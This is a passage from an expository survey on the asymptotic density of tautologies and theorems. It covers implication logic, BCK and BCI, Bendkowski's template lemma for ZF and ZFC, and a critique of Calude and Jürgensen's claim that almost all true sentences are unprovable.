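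To find the classical tautologies, Lescanne's program first discarded formulas that one obvious assignment makes false, then tried every assignment on the rest. Trying every assignment is impractical for a formula with dozens of variables, so the program gave all variables beyond a fixed number the same name. Merging variables can turn a non-tautology into a tautology but never the reverse, so the program could safely reject any formula that failed after merging. In this sample, that test eliminated every formula with too many variables to check in full.

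The search found 759 classical tautologies. Lescanne then applied a simple test for intuitionistic validity based only on a formula's form. A formula with goal p passes if its premises include p, or both q and q → p for some q. The test first deletes premises that are themselves theorems of these kinds, since a provable premise adds nothing. It also accepts formulas in which some premise is identical to a whole formula further to the right, as in A → (B → A) for A of any length.

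Of the 759 tautologies, 733 passed. Lescanne did not determine whether the other 26 have constructive proofs, so the intuitionistic share in this sample is at least 96.6 per cent. The sampling error is a little over one percentage point either way.

Most of the 733 are probably simple tautologies. At size 100 the ratio B(99)/B(100) is about 0.034, so around 660 of 20,000 formulas should be simple tautologies. The remaining easy theorems take only slightly more work to recognise.

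Lescanne's counts also exposed an error in the original theorem, which gave the share of simple tautologies as e·log(n)/n. Genitrini and colleagues removed the extra factor of e in an erratum. The correction did not affect the limit of 1.

Lescanne suggests that the abundance of easily proved theorems may help explain why SAT solvers are so efficient. These programs look for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true, and they often succeed on formulas that would be hopeless in the worst case. But SAT solvers usually run on encodings of practical problems, such as checking a circuit design, and there is no reason to expect such formulas to resemble uniformly random ones. The experiment is therefore very little evidence about SAT solvers, though it is good evidence about random implication formulas.

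### One premise matters and the rest do not

If almost all tautologies are simple, then any logic that proves the simple ones proves almost all of them. Intuitionistic logic is much stronger than it needs to be for this. Grygiel and colleagues show that a far weaker system, BCK, is enough. It has one rule of inference, which derives B from A and A → B, and three axiom schemes:

- B: (φ → ψ) → ((χ → φ) → (χ → ψ))
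- C: (φ → (ψ → χ)) → (ψ → (φ → χ))
- K: φ → (ψ → φ)

In effect, a BCK proof may use each assumption at most once. BCK therefore cannot prove (p → (p → q)) → (p → q), because its proof must use p twice.

Simple tautologies don't require anything like that. BCK proves p → p. Scheme K (weakening) then lets us add any number of premises in front, and scheme C lets us reorder them. This yields every simple tautology, so the share of classical tautologies that BCK proves tends to 1 as k grows.

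BCI drops weakening by replacing K with φ → φ, so a proof must use each assumption exactly once. By the earlier parity count, BCI theorems have an upper density of at most 1/2^(k−1), whereas BCK theorems have a lower density of at least about 1/k. With ten variables, BCI proves at most about 2 per cent as many long formulas as BCK, and the proportion tends to 0 as k grows.

A logic in which assumptions can't be reused still proves almost all long tautologies, but one in which every assumption must be used loses nearly all of them. This fits what the formulas look like. In a typical simple tautology of size 1,000, the only premise that matters is a single variable, which is also the conclusion. Nearly all of the other 998 variable occurrences are in premises the proof doesn't use.

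### Why the full language gives 5/8

No similar result holds for full propositional logic, though Genitrini, Kozik and Zaionc had expected one. Genitrini and Kozik proved that when formulas may contain →, ∧, ∨ and the constant ⊥ ("false"), the share of classical tautologies that are intuitionistically valid tends to 5/8. The limit is the same for k variables with k going to infinity and for formulas counted up to renaming.

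They again look for tautologies that need only one coincidence, but the richer language has more places where it can happen. Call an occurrence of a variable or of ⊥ positive if one can reach it from the outside of the formula through only "or" and the right-hand sides of implications. If a positive occurrence is true, the whole formula is true. An occurrence is negative if it is the left-hand side of an implication that one can reach in the same way, or is joined to the rest of that left-hand side only by "and". If a negative occurrence is false, the whole formula is true. In (p ∧ q) → (r ∨ p), the first p and q are negative, while r and the second p are positive.

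Two kinds of tautology follow directly:

- ⊥ occurs negatively, as in (q ∧ ⊥) → r. The left-hand side can never be true.
- The same variable occurs both positively and negatively, as in (p ∧ q) → (r ∨ p) or p ∨ (p → q). Whether the variable is true or false, one of the two occurrences makes the formula true.

A long random formula has an average of 5/8 negative occurrences, each of which is ⊥ with probability about 1/k. It also has an average of 11/8 pairs of one positive and one negative occurrence, and each pair shares a variable with probability about 1/k. The two kinds of tautology therefore have a combined density of about (5/8 + 11/8)/k = 2/k. All other tautologies need at least two such coincidences, so their density is of order 1/k².

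Every tautology with a negative ⊥ is valid in intuitionistic logic, because anything follows from a falsehood there too. When a tautology has a repeated variable, its intuitionistic validity depends on where the two occurrences are. In (p ∧ q) → (r ∨ p), they are on opposite sides of the same implication. A proof of the left side gives a proof of p, which proves the right side, so the formula is intuitionistically valid. In p ∨ (p → q), the positive p is outside the implication, joined to it by an "or". A constructive proof of an "or" has to prove one of its sides, and neither p nor p → q is provable by itself, so the formula is not intuitionistically valid. Replacing q with ⊥ gives the excluded middle.

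Of the 11/8 pairs, on average 5/8 are on opposite sides of the same implication and 6/8 are not. The intuitionistic share of tautologies is therefore

(5/8 + 5/8) ÷ (5/8 + 11/8) = 5/8.

Genitrini and Kozik also give the limits for smaller languages:

| Connectives and constants | Share of classical tautologies that are intuitionistically valid |
|---|---|
| → | 1 |
| →, ∨ | 3/13 ≈ 0.23 |
| →, ∨, ⊥ | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 |
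| →, ∨, ∧ | 5/11 ≈ 0.45 |
| →, ∨, ∧, ⊥ | 5/8 ≈ 0.63 |

The share falls below 1 only if the language contains "or", since otherwise the repeated variable cannot occur on both sides of an "or". Removing ⊥ eliminates the tautologies that depend on it, which are all intuitionistically valid, so the share drops from 5/8 to (5/8) ÷ (11/8) = 5/11.

The figure for → and ∨ is low for a different reason. In the full language, an "and" outside the premises stops everything beneath it from being positive, and nothing in this language has that effect. The average number of pairs therefore rises from 11/8 to 26, but only six of these are on opposite sides of the same implication, which gives 6/26, or 3/13. Tautologies are thus about 13 times as common in this language as in the full one, with a density of about 26/k for large k, but more than three quarters of them have no constructive proof.

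## The share of theorems in first-order theories

Sorting formulas by truth table works in propositional logic because a fixed number of variables allows only finitely many truth tables. It doesn't work with quantifiers, because even a language with a single relation symbol has infinitely many sentences that all differ in meaning. For theories as strong as arithmetic, no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems. Still, a crude observation shows that theorems make up a positive share of all sentences.

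The observation comes from the 2009 mailing-list exchange about the idea that a random sentence of arithmetic is undecidable (neither provable nor refutable) in Peano arithmetic (PA), which Chow found implicit in remarks by Nik Weaver. Shipman replied that this is false under the most obvious grammars. A nonzero fraction of sentences begin with "((0=0) ∨ (", and PA proves all of these. Another nonzero fraction begin with "((0=S(0)) ∧ (", where S(0) is the successor of 0, and PA refutes all of those. Shipman also expected almost every long sentence to contain the statement that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is true. But a sentence with an undecidable part can still be decidable. For example, PA easily proves "0 = 0 or PA is consistent".

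Shipman did not prove that these fractions stay above zero. Friedman thought random sentences were a reasonable research topic and had considered it, but had no results. Bendkowski later proved that the fractions stay above zero for the language of set theory.

### Counting formulas, then sentences

Bendkowski's language has the relation symbol ∈, the quantifiers ∀ and ∃, and any set of connectives that can express every truth function. It replaces named variables with de Bruijn indices, which count the quantifiers between a variable and the quantifier that binds it. Bendkowski writes the indices in unary, so 3 is SSS0 and index n takes n + 1 symbols. An index that points beyond the outermost quantifier represents a free variable.

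The generating function for a single index is z + z² + z³ + … = z/(1 − z). If NAND is the only connective, the generating function Φ for all formulas therefore satisfies

Φ = z · (z/(1 − z))² + 2zΦ + zΦ².

The first term covers atomic formulas such as 0 ∈ 1, the second covers formulas that begin with one of the two quantifiers, and the third covers NANDs of two formulas. This is a quadratic equation in Φ, and its solution has a singularity where

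(1 − 2z)(1 − z) = 2z².

The left side expands to 1 − 3z + 2z². The squares cancel, which leaves z = 1/3 exactly. Writing ρ for the singularity nearest to zero, we have ρ = 1/3, and the number of formulas grows like 3ⁿ/n^(3/2). With "not", "and" and "or" instead of NAND, the condition becomes (1 − 3z)(1 − z) = 2√2 · z², so that

ρ = 1/(2 + √(1 + 2√2)) ≈ 0.2527,

and each extra symbol multiplies the number of formulas by nearly four.

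Sentences are harder to count than formulas. After an initial ∀, the rest of a sentence may contain a free index, because the ∀ will bind it. If the rest begins with another quantifier, what follows may contain two different free indices, and so on. Bendkowski calls a formula m-open if putting m quantifiers in front of it makes it a sentence. Sentences are the 0-open formulas. With NAND, the generating functions satisfy

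Φₘ = z · (z(1 − zᵐ)/(1 − z))² + 2zΦₘ₊₁ + zΦₘ².

Finding Φ₀ requires Φ₁, which requires Φ₂, and so on without end, never returning to an earlier unknown. The Drmota–Lalley–Woods theorem requires a finite system in which every unknown depends on every other, so it applies to formulas but not to sentences. The same obstacle arises for closed lambda terms. *On the enumeration of closures and environments* (2018) notes that the standard tools give no asymptotic expansion for them, and *On the number of lambda terms with prescribed size* (2015) determined their number only up to a constant factor.

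Bendkowski, Bodini and Dovgal (2019) avoided this difficulty in *Statistical properties of lambda terms*. Their theorem applies to infinite chains of equations that approach a limiting equation exponentially fast, and it shows that every unknown in the chain has the same singularity as the limiting equation. Here the limiting equation is the one for all formulas. The chain converges fast enough because the mth equation leaves out only indices of m or more, each of which takes at least m + 1 symbols.

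The number of m-open formulas of size n is therefore approximately

Cₘ · ρ⁻ⁿ · n^(−3/2),

where only the constant Cₘ depends on m. Bendkowski prints ρⁿ in place of ρ⁻ⁿ. That must be a slip, since ρ is below 1 and the counts would then shrink as formulas get longer.

Solving the chain numerically gives the ratios between the constants. About 71 per cent of long formulas are sentences if NAND is the only connective, and about 78 per cent with "not", "and" and "or". Free indices are fairly rare because these formulas contain many quantifiers, and an index that reaches past many of them adds a lot to a formula's length.

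### The template lemma

A template is a formula with a hole, written [·], in place of one atomic formula. Its size d is the number of symbols outside the hole. If every m-open formula put into the hole yields a sentence, then by Bendkowski's lemma the resulting sentences have positive density among all sentences.

The proof is a division. Sentences of size n that fit the template correspond one to one to m-open formulas of size n − d. Their share is

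Cₘ ρ^−(n−d) (n − d)^(−3/2) ÷ (C₀ ρ⁻ⁿ n^(−3/2)),

which tends to Cₘρᵈ/C₀. Because of the slip, the paper has ρᵈ in the denominator. For a template of size 10 in the NAND language whose hole takes only sentences, that would give a "density" of 3¹⁰ = 59,049. The lemma itself survives the correction, since ρᵈ is positive too, but the corrected formula shows how small the density can be. Each additional symbol in the template divides it by 3 with NAND and by almost 4 with "not", "and" and "or".

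If the hole takes only sentences, m = 0 and the density is exactly ρᵈ. Quantifiers in front of the hole raise the density somewhat, because more formulas fit. With NAND, for example, the template ∀[·] has size 1 and density 0.40 instead of 1/3. Together, ∀[·] and ∃[·] account for 80 per cent of long sentences.

To apply the lemma to theorems, Bendkowski takes a logically valid sentence τ and uses the template [·] ∨ τ. Every sentence of this form is valid, so every theory proves it. Every sentence of the form [·] ∧ ¬τ is contradictory, so no consistent theory proves it. The theorems of a consistent theory therefore have a lower density above 0 and an upper density below 1. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory is inconsistent exactly when its theorems have density 1.

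In the language with "not", "and" and "or", the shortest valid sentences have nine symbols. One of them is ∀(0 ∈ 0 ∨ ¬(0 ∈ 0)), "every set is or is not a member of itself". With this sentence as τ, the template [·] ∨ τ has size 10 and density ρ¹⁰, or about 1.06 in a million. Three other valid sentences are equally short (∃ can replace ∀, and the negation can come first), and each of the four can go on either side of the hole. Together, the resulting eight templates guarantee that at least about 8.5 sentences in a million are theorems.

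For a particular theory one can do better, since τ need only be provable in the theory, not valid. For example, ZF proves the five-symbol sentence ∀¬(0 ∈ 0), "no set is a member of itself".

| Template, with "not", "and" and "or" | Size | Density | Sentences of this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀[·] | 1 | 0.295 | can be true or false |
| ¬[·] | 1 | 0.253 | can be true or false |
| [·] ∧ ∀(0 ∈ 0) | 5 | 1 in 970 | refutable in ZF |
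| [·] ∨ ∀¬(0 ∈ 0) | 6 | 1 in 3,800 | theorems of ZF |
| [·] ∨ ∀(0 ∈ 0 ∨ ¬(0 ∈ 0)) | 10 | 1 in 940,000 | logically valid |

ZF has four theorems of five symbols. Putting each of them on either side of the hole raises the lower bound on the share of theorems to 0.2 per cent. Doing the same with the two shortest refutable sentences, ∀(0 ∈ 0) and ∃(0 ∈ 0), shows that at least 0.4 per cent of long sentences are refutable.

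Negation gives a much better upper limit. Suppose that the theorems of a consistent theory have density p. Putting ¬ in front of each theorem produces sentences that the theory does not prove, and these have density ρp. Therefore p + ρp is at most 1, and p is at most 1/(1 + ρ), or about 0.80. If ZF is consistent and the density of its theorems exists, that density is known only to lie between 0.2 and 80 per cent.

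Nobody knows where in that range the density lies. In general, one cannot count theorems size by size, as one can tautologies, because no algorithm recognises all the non-theorems. Shipman guessed that the probability that a sentence of arithmetic is decidable is equivalent, in a strong sense, to Chaitin's number Omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. An algorithm can approach Omega from below by running more and more programs, but no algorithm can compute its digits.

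A theorem density could be even less accessible than that. An algorithm can list a theory's theorems, but a finite part of the list leaves the limit open. With a device that could tell whether any given program halts, one could approximate the density from above. One could ask whether a search for a size above n with a theorem share above q would ever succeed. A "no" would prove that the density is at most q, and repeating the question for other values of n and q would give bounds that approach the density. *Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets* (2013) shows that, for sets of whole numbers that an algorithm can list, the possible densities are exactly the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be approximated in this way. Being able to list theorems therefore does not by itself make their density easier to find.

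### ZF and ZFC

ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics, is ZF plus the axiom of choice, which is independent of ZF (neither provable nor refutable) if ZF is consistent. Bendkowski's comparison of the two theories uses the template

(τ ∨ [·]) → φ,

where τ is again valid and φ is the axiom of choice. Whatever sentence goes into the hole, the left side of the arrow is provable, so the whole sentence is equivalent to φ. ZFC proves it and ZF does not. By the lemma, these sentences have positive density, so a positive share of all sentences are theorems of ZFC but not of ZF. If both theorem densities exist, that of ZFC is strictly larger.

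This contradicts what Marek Zaionc's research group had expected. In its summary of *Quantitative study of set theory*, a project funded by Poland's National Science Centre (NCN) under the same grant that supported Bendkowski's paper, the group asked whether ZF and ZFC have densities and said it believed the two theories are asymptotically identical. The belief was natural given the results on implication formulas, where logics far weaker than classical logic still prove almost all tautologies. But in those results the number of variables either grows without limit or is unlimited from the start, which makes a particular short formula ever less likely to appear at a particular place. Bendkowski's size model has no such effect. It resembles implication logic with a fixed number of variables, where the tautologies without a constructive proof also keep a positive share.

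The proof guarantees only a tiny gap between the theories. The axiom of choice says that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which overlap, some set has exactly one member in common with each of them. Written with only ∈, quantifiers, "not", "and" and "or", one economical version takes 101 symbols. The template needs twelve more, so its density is ρ¹¹³, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁸. Other templates would add to that, and the true gap may be much larger, but the proof gives no reason to think so. Bendkowski calls any set with positive density "asymptotically large", but a gap of the guaranteed size would be too small for anyone to detect by sampling sentences.

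The same argument shows that adding any independent sentence to a consistent theory adds a set of theorems with positive density. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives a new independent sentence for each extended theory (as long as an algorithm can still list the axioms), so one can repeat the step forever. The added densities must shrink towards zero, because the sets of new theorems do not overlap and so their densities cannot add up to more than 1.

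The template also answers a version of Chow's question for set theory. The sentences it produces are all equivalent to the axiom of choice, so ZF, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute them. In that case both the decidable and the undecidable sentences of ZF keep a positive share, and neither "almost all sentences are decidable" nor "almost all sentences are undecidable" is true. The undecidable sentences don't have to be varied or interesting, since those from this template all restate the axiom of choice with different padding. The same kind of padding can also be used against any method that predicts truth from a sentence's form.

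### Can ZFC settle whether its density exists?

Nobody has proved that the theorems of ZFC have a density. Bendkowski proves that ZFC, if consistent, cannot disprove that they have one.

If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that its theorems have no density. Such a proof would also show that they do not have density 1. A theory is inconsistent exactly when its theorems have density 1, so if ZFC proves this equivalence for itself, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. For the same reason, ZFC cannot prove that the density exists and is less than 1.

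The argument assumes that the proof of the equivalence can be carried out in ZFC. Bendkowski does not do this, because it would be laborious, but considers it safe to assume that it can be done. Bendkowski was unsure whether it can also be done in ZF, because the proof relies on deep theorems of analytic combinatorics that might use the axiom of choice. This should not be an obstacle, because the equivalence is a statement about whole numbers, and Gödel's work on constructible sets implies that ZF proves every such statement that ZFC proves.

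The result depends more on ZFC's inability to prove its own consistency than on counting sentences. If ZFC were inconsistent, every sentence would be a theorem, and the density would exist and equal 1. A theory that adds the consistency of ZFC as an axiom can exclude this case, and Bendkowski's argument does not rule out that such a theory could prove or disprove that the density exists. Whether ZFC can prove that the density exists is still open. Showing that it cannot would require a model of ZFC in which the theorems of ZFC have no density. Bendkowski speculates that building one would take a mixture of analytic methods and forcing, a set-theoretic technique for constructing models with prescribed properties.

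### Other ways to write variables

The proof of the lemma depends on writing indices in unary. In binary, an index of m takes only about log₂ m symbols, so even indices that point far away are short. The equations for m-open formulas then approach their limit much more slowly than the theorem on infinite chains requires. The lemma may still be true for binary indices, but this proof does not establish it.

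Named variables cause a more serious problem if every occurrence has weight one and formulas that differ only in variable names count as the same. A variable in a long formula can then refer to any of many quantifiers without increasing the formula's size. Gittenberger and Larcher note that the number of lambda terms grows faster than any exponential under a comparable measure. With such growth, the d symbols that a template uses no longer reduce the number of formulas by a fixed factor of ρᵈ. The reduction increases with n, so the template's share tends to zero. Theorems could still have positive density in such a model, but a single template would not prove it.

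Unprovable truths can keep a positive share when the notation is compact. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* (2023) gives an argument, which it credits to Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen, about sentences of arithmetic that say of a particular string of binary digits that it is random. A string is random in this sense if no program much shorter than the string prints it. Three facts are needed:

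- The part of the sentence that expresses "is random" has a fixed length, so if c is the number of extra bits it takes, these sentences make up a share of 2⁻ᶜ at every sufficiently large length.
- Almost all of them are true, because there are too few short programs to print more than a small fraction of the long strings.
- A sound theory whose theorems an algorithm can list proves none of them beyond a certain length. Otherwise a short program could search the theorems for the first proof that some string of length n is random, and print that string. The program needs only about log₂ n bits to specify n, so the string would not be random after all.

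The phrase "is random" acts as a template here, filled by a string instead of a formula. Unlike the padded versions of the axiom of choice, each of these sentences makes a claim about a different string. The argument would fail with unary numerals, which would make the sentences exponentially longer than the strings they describe. It does not extend to Calude and Jürgensen's stronger claim in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, that the provable share of true sentences tends to zero, because templates such as [·] ∨ τ produce truths that are all provable.

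Zaionc's project on ZF and ZFC ran from July 2019 to April 2023, according to Jagiellonian University's staff page *prof. dr hab. Marek Zaionc*. Neither that page nor Zaionc's publication list, *Marek Zaionc*, includes a later paper on first-order theories; the most recent entry on both is a 2024 article about fuzzy logics. The project's first goal was to show that the theorems of ZF have a density, and Bendkowski's paper leaves open whether they do.

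## Are almost all true sentences unprovable?

Unprovable truths of the form "this string is random" can make up a positive share of all sentences. In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen make the much stronger claim that almost every true sentence is unprovable in any consistent and sound theory that is strong enough for arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. According to their theorem, the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to 0 as n grows, while the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above zero.

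The theorem is false for ordinary notations. Its proof relies on two incompatible assumptions about notation, and under either one, the fraction of true sentences with trivial proofs does not tend to zero. But the argument starts from a correct and striking theorem by Gregory Chaitin, and some of the argument still holds.

### Kolmogorov complexity and Chaitin's theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The shortest program that prints the record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself. Switching to a different programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages.

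Most strings are complex because there are too few short programs to produce them all. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 5,000 bits, so fewer than one in 2⁹⁹⁹ of the 6,000-bit strings has a complexity of 5,000 or less. Yet ZFC cannot prove that any specific 6,000-bit string has a complexity above 5,000, as *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) points out.

This is an instance of Chaitin's 1974 incompleteness theorem. Every theory of the kind described above has a number L such that the theory proves no sentence of the form "K(x) > k" with k above L. The proof is the search argument already used for random strings. If the theory proved "K(x) > k" for some x, a program could list the theorems until it reached one of that form, and print its x. The program needs about log₂ k bits for k and a fixed number c of bits for the axioms and the search. For large k the total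 is less than k, which is impossible if the theory is sound. For example, if c were 4,000 and k were 5,000, a program of about 4,013 bits would print a string that, according to the theorem it found, needs more than 5,000.

This argument only requires the theory to be consistent. The program's run is a finite computation that the theory can check, so the theory would also prove that x has a short program, contradicting itself. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) makes this explicit with a function that turns any proof that a number's complexity exceeds a certain computable threshold into a proof of 0 = 1.

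The theorem only limits what a theory can prove about individual strings. The counting argument is elementary, so ZFC does prove that nearly all 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000. Someone who picks a 6,000-bit string by tossing coins can be almost certain that its complexity is above 5,000, even though ZFC cannot prove it. Porter (2021), in *Revisiting Chaitin’s Incompleteness Theorem*, interprets the theorem as a tradeoff in which we gain a strong definition of randomness but lose the ability to certify that anything is random.

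### The heuristic principle

Chaitin concluded more generally that the theorems of a theory cannot be significantly more complex than the theory itself, a claim known as the heuristic principle. In his metaphor, ten pounds of axioms cannot yield a twenty-pound theorem.

Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, traces the objections. Taken literally, with weight measured by K, the principle is false. Only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given bound, but a theory has infinitely many theorems, so most of them are more complex than its axioms. Don Fallis made this point in 1996. For example, Peano arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every n, even when n is far more complex than the Peano axioms. Panu Raatikainen added in 1998 that the metaphor confuses the complexity of a theorem with the complexity that a theorem states something else has.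 Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits only the latter. By then Chaitin had retreated to a version that restates his incompleteness theorem: axioms cannot prove that a specific object is much more complex than the axioms themselves.

Calude and Jürgensen tried to save the original principle with a different measure. They noticed that n + 1 = 1 + n is complex only because it is long, so they subtract the length:

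δ(x) = H(x) − |x|.

Here |x| is the length of x, and H is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts only self-delimiting programs. These programs mark their own end, so no program is the beginning of another. A self-delimiting program for a typical string of n bits must contain the n bits and also specify where they stop, which takes a little over log₂ n more bits. So for most strings, δ grows without limit as n increases, but very slowly.

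### The proof

For sentences written in binary, the argument has four steps:

1. Theorems obey the grammar of their language, which keeps H(x) below |x| plus a constant. So there is a number N such that δ(x) ≤ N for every theorem x.
2. If a string x of length n has δ(x) ≤ N, then some self-delimiting program of at most n + N bits prints it. Give each program of length i the weight 2⁻ⁱ. Because no program is the beginning of another, all the weights together add up to at most 1 (this is Kraft's inequality), and so the weight of the programs of length i tends to 0 as i grows. The programs of up to n + N bits are therefore a vanishing fraction of 2ⁿ⁺ᴺ. Since N is fixed, they are also vanishingly few compared with the 2ⁿ strings of length n.
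3. It follows that theorems are a vanishing share of all strings.
4. Now fix a number m and consider the sentences "H(x) > m". Only finitely many strings have complexity m or less, so the sentence is true for every sufficiently long x. Its length is |x| + c, where c is the length of the part that says "H( ) > m". At each large length n there are 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ such sentences, so true sentences make up at least 2⁻ᶜ of all strings.

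If theorems make up a vanishing share of all strings but true sentences do not, then theorems also make up a vanishing share of true sentences, so almost all true sentences are unprovable.

Grenet (2018), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, corrected an error in this proof and filled a gap. The error concerns alphabets with more than two characters. Calude and Jürgensen's sample language for arithmetic has fifteen, each carrying log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 bits, but their formula for δ rounds this up and subtracts 4 bits per character. Over a thousand characters, the rounding adds up to 93 bits. Every sufficiently long string then has a low δ, whether or not it is a theorem, so the counting in step 2 fails. Grenet rounds only once, after multiplying by the length, and reproves the affected results.

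The gap was the bound on δ for theorems, which Calude and Jürgensen had justified only by referring to syntactical constraints. Grenet gives an argument that uses a short string, such as "++", that cannot occur in a well-formed formula. Adding "++" after a formula marks where it ends, so the result can serve as a self-delimiting program for a machine that copies its input up to the marker. The complexity of a formula is therefore at most its length plus a constant.

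Grenet observes that this holds for all well-formed formulas, not just for theorems. Relatedly, Grenet's restatement of the main theorem omits, without comment, the claim that truths keep a positive share.

### Two kinds of notation

Every share in the proof is a fraction of all strings of length n, most of which are gibberish. The bound on δ requires a grammar that shows where a sentence ends. The argument that truths are common requires that any string can be put inside a sentence by adding a fixed number of symbols. These requirements conflict, because the inserted string could contain "++" or any other end marker, so no marker can reliably show where a sentence ends.

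Salehi found the conflict in a different way. For any sentence S, the sentence "falsity implies S", where falsity is a fixed contradiction, is a tautology, so every theory proves it. It is longer than S by a fixed number of characters and at least about as complex, because a program that prints it needs only a small change to print S alone. So δ of the tautology is at least δ(S) minus a constant. If sentences can have arbitrarily high δ, then theorems can too, and the heuristic principle also fails for δ.

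Salehi relies on a corollary in Calude and Jürgensen's paper for the existence of such sentences, but that corollary is about strings. Whether any sentences have a high δ depends on the notation.

Suppose first that any string can be put into a sentence with a constant number of extra bits, for example because a fixed header followed by any string x encodes "H(x) > m". The argument that truths are common is then correct. But a different header can encode "x has non-zero length", an example that *Average-Case Hardness of Proving Tautologies and Theorems* (Monroe, 2022) gives. The theory proves this for every x except the empty string. If the header has d bits, theorems make up at least 2⁻ᵈ of all strings at every length, so they are not rare. The mistake is in the bound on δ. A header followed by x is about as complex as x, so for most x the δ of the whole sentence grows without limit, as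 Salehi's argument requires.

In an ordinary notation, where the grammar shows where a sentence ends, the bound on δ is correct and theorems are a vanishing share of all strings. So are sentences in general, whether true or false. No sentence can contain "++", and in the fifteen-character alphabet only about 1.5 per cent of strings of 1,000 characters avoid it. Fewer than one in a billion billion strings of 10,000 characters do, and a sentence has to obey many other rules as well.

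The argument fails in this case because c grows with the length of x instead of staying constant. A sentence of arithmetic cannot contain a string of arbitrary characters, so it must refer to the string by a number. Names for particular numbers use only six of the fifteen characters (0, s for "successor", +, · and the two parentheses). There are too few short combinations of these six characters to name every string, so naming most of the 15ⁿ strings of length n takes at least about 1.5n characters.

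| | Any string fits into a sentence at constant cost | The grammar shows where a sentence ends |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems have bounded δ | false | true, but so do all sentences |
| Theorems are a vanishing share of all strings | false | true |
| Truths keep a positive share of all strings | true | false |
| The provable share of truths tends to 0 | false | false |

So each notation makes one half of the proof work, but the conclusion doesn't follow in either. In the ordinary notation, δ also can't explain why sentences are unprovable. Calude and Jürgensen infer that every sentence with δ above N is unprovable, but for a large enough N there are no such sentences. They also ask whether any true but unprovable sentences have a low δ, and in this notation all of them do.

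### Counting only sentences

The bottom right entry of the table still needs an argument, because if theorems and truths are both vanishing shares of all strings, the ratio between them could be anything. Dividing by the number of sentences instead would be more natural, and Calude and Jürgensen list as an open problem whether the probability that a sentence of length n is provable tends to 0.

The share of theorems among sentences of length n does not tend to 0 as n grows. Bendkowski's template lemma implies this for one notation for set theory, and a cruder argument works for the fifteen-character language of arithmetic. Let Sₙ be the number of sentences of length n. Turning a sentence φ into (0=0)∨(φ) adds eight characters and always produces a theorem. So there are at least Sₙ₋₈ theorems of length n, and their share of all sentences of that length is at least Sₙ₋₈/Sₙ. If this ratio tended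 to 0, Sₙ would eventually grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot exceed 15ⁿ, the number of all strings of length n.

The same reasoning shows that the upper density of the theorems is at least 1/15⁸, or about one in 2.6 billion. There are no more truths than sentences, so the provable share of truths is also at least about that large infinitely often. The bound is tiny, and other templates would raise it, but any positive bound refutes the claim that the share tends to 0. The argument needs only a finite alphabet and a way to attach a harmless clause to any sentence using a fixed number of extra symbols.

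A better measure of complexity would not help either. Grenet looked for alternatives to δ and required, among other things, that theorems have bounded complexity and that strings of bounded complexity be a vanishing share of all strings. These two conditions are hard to meet together. Complexity itself fails because only finitely many strings lie below any bound, while a theory has infinitely many theorems. Complexity divided by length fails because it is bounded for every string. Complexity divided by the logarithm of length fails because a theory has exponentially many theorems of a given length, and too few strings stay under the bound. If the second condition were about sentences instead of strings, no measure could satisfy both, since theorems would then have to be a vanishing share of sentences, which they are not.

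Salehi shows that some measures do satisfy the heuristic principle, but the simplest are very coarse. One gives weight 0 to every sentence that is true in a fixed structure and weight 1 to all others. Axioms of weight 0 then never prove a theorem of weight 1, because true sentences imply only true sentences. Whole-number measures that satisfy the principle cannot be much finer, because they take only finitely many values. A contradiction proves every sentence and every sentence proves a tautology, so all weights lie between the weights of those two.

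One can, though, rig a notation so that Calude and Jürgensen's conclusion is true. Suppose a string counts as random if its complexity is at least half its length. In the rigged notation, a 1 followed by any string x of bits means "x is random", and every other sentence is a 0 followed by its usual binary code with each bit doubled. Half of all strings are then sentences about randomness. Nearly all of these are true, and by Chaitin's theorem only finitely many are provable. There are at most 2^(n/2) other sentences of length n, a negligible number by comparison, so almost all true sentences are unprovable. The argument with (0=0) does not apply, because attaching that clause to a sentence about randomness roughly doubles its length.

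But if a 1 followed by x means "x has non-zero length" instead, almost all truths are provable. Nobody would write mathematics in either notation, but together they show that the proportion of provable truths depends on the notation as much as on the theory, and that facts about incompleteness alone cannot determine it.

### What remains true

A weaker result holds if the notation can include any string in a sentence with only a constant number of extra symbols. Unprovable truths of the form "x is random" then have positive upper density, and Monroe remarks that provable sentences do too. *Ruling Out Short Proofs of Unprovable Sentences is Hard* obtains such a notation by modifying Peano arithmetic to write strings as binary numbers.

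Under the definition of randomness used for the rigged notation, fewer than one in 500 trillion 100-bit strings fail to be random. Calude and Jürgensen's own sentences, "H(x) > m" with a fixed m, are true for all sufficiently long strings x. If m is above Chaitin's threshold, the theory proves none of them. Their argument that truths are common is therefore also an argument that unprovable truths are common, and it is sound wherever the overhead is constant.

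Padding gives the same pair of results in the ordinary notation of arithmetic as it did in set theory. For any sentence φ, one can join a true but unprovable sentence G to (0=0)∨(φ) with "and". Unlike the sentences about random strings, the resulting sentences are all equivalent to G.

In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, Monroe (2026) considers adding a true axiom "x is random" to a suitable theory, where x is any sufficiently long string. Monroe conjectures that the original theory needs exponentially long proofs to show that the enlarged theory has no proof of a contradiction of up to n bits. In propositional form, these statements would give families of hard-to-prove tautologies for almost all strings x. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (Monroe, 2026) cautions that "almost all" would describe the density among strings, not among all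 formulas.

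## The zero-one law for first-order logic

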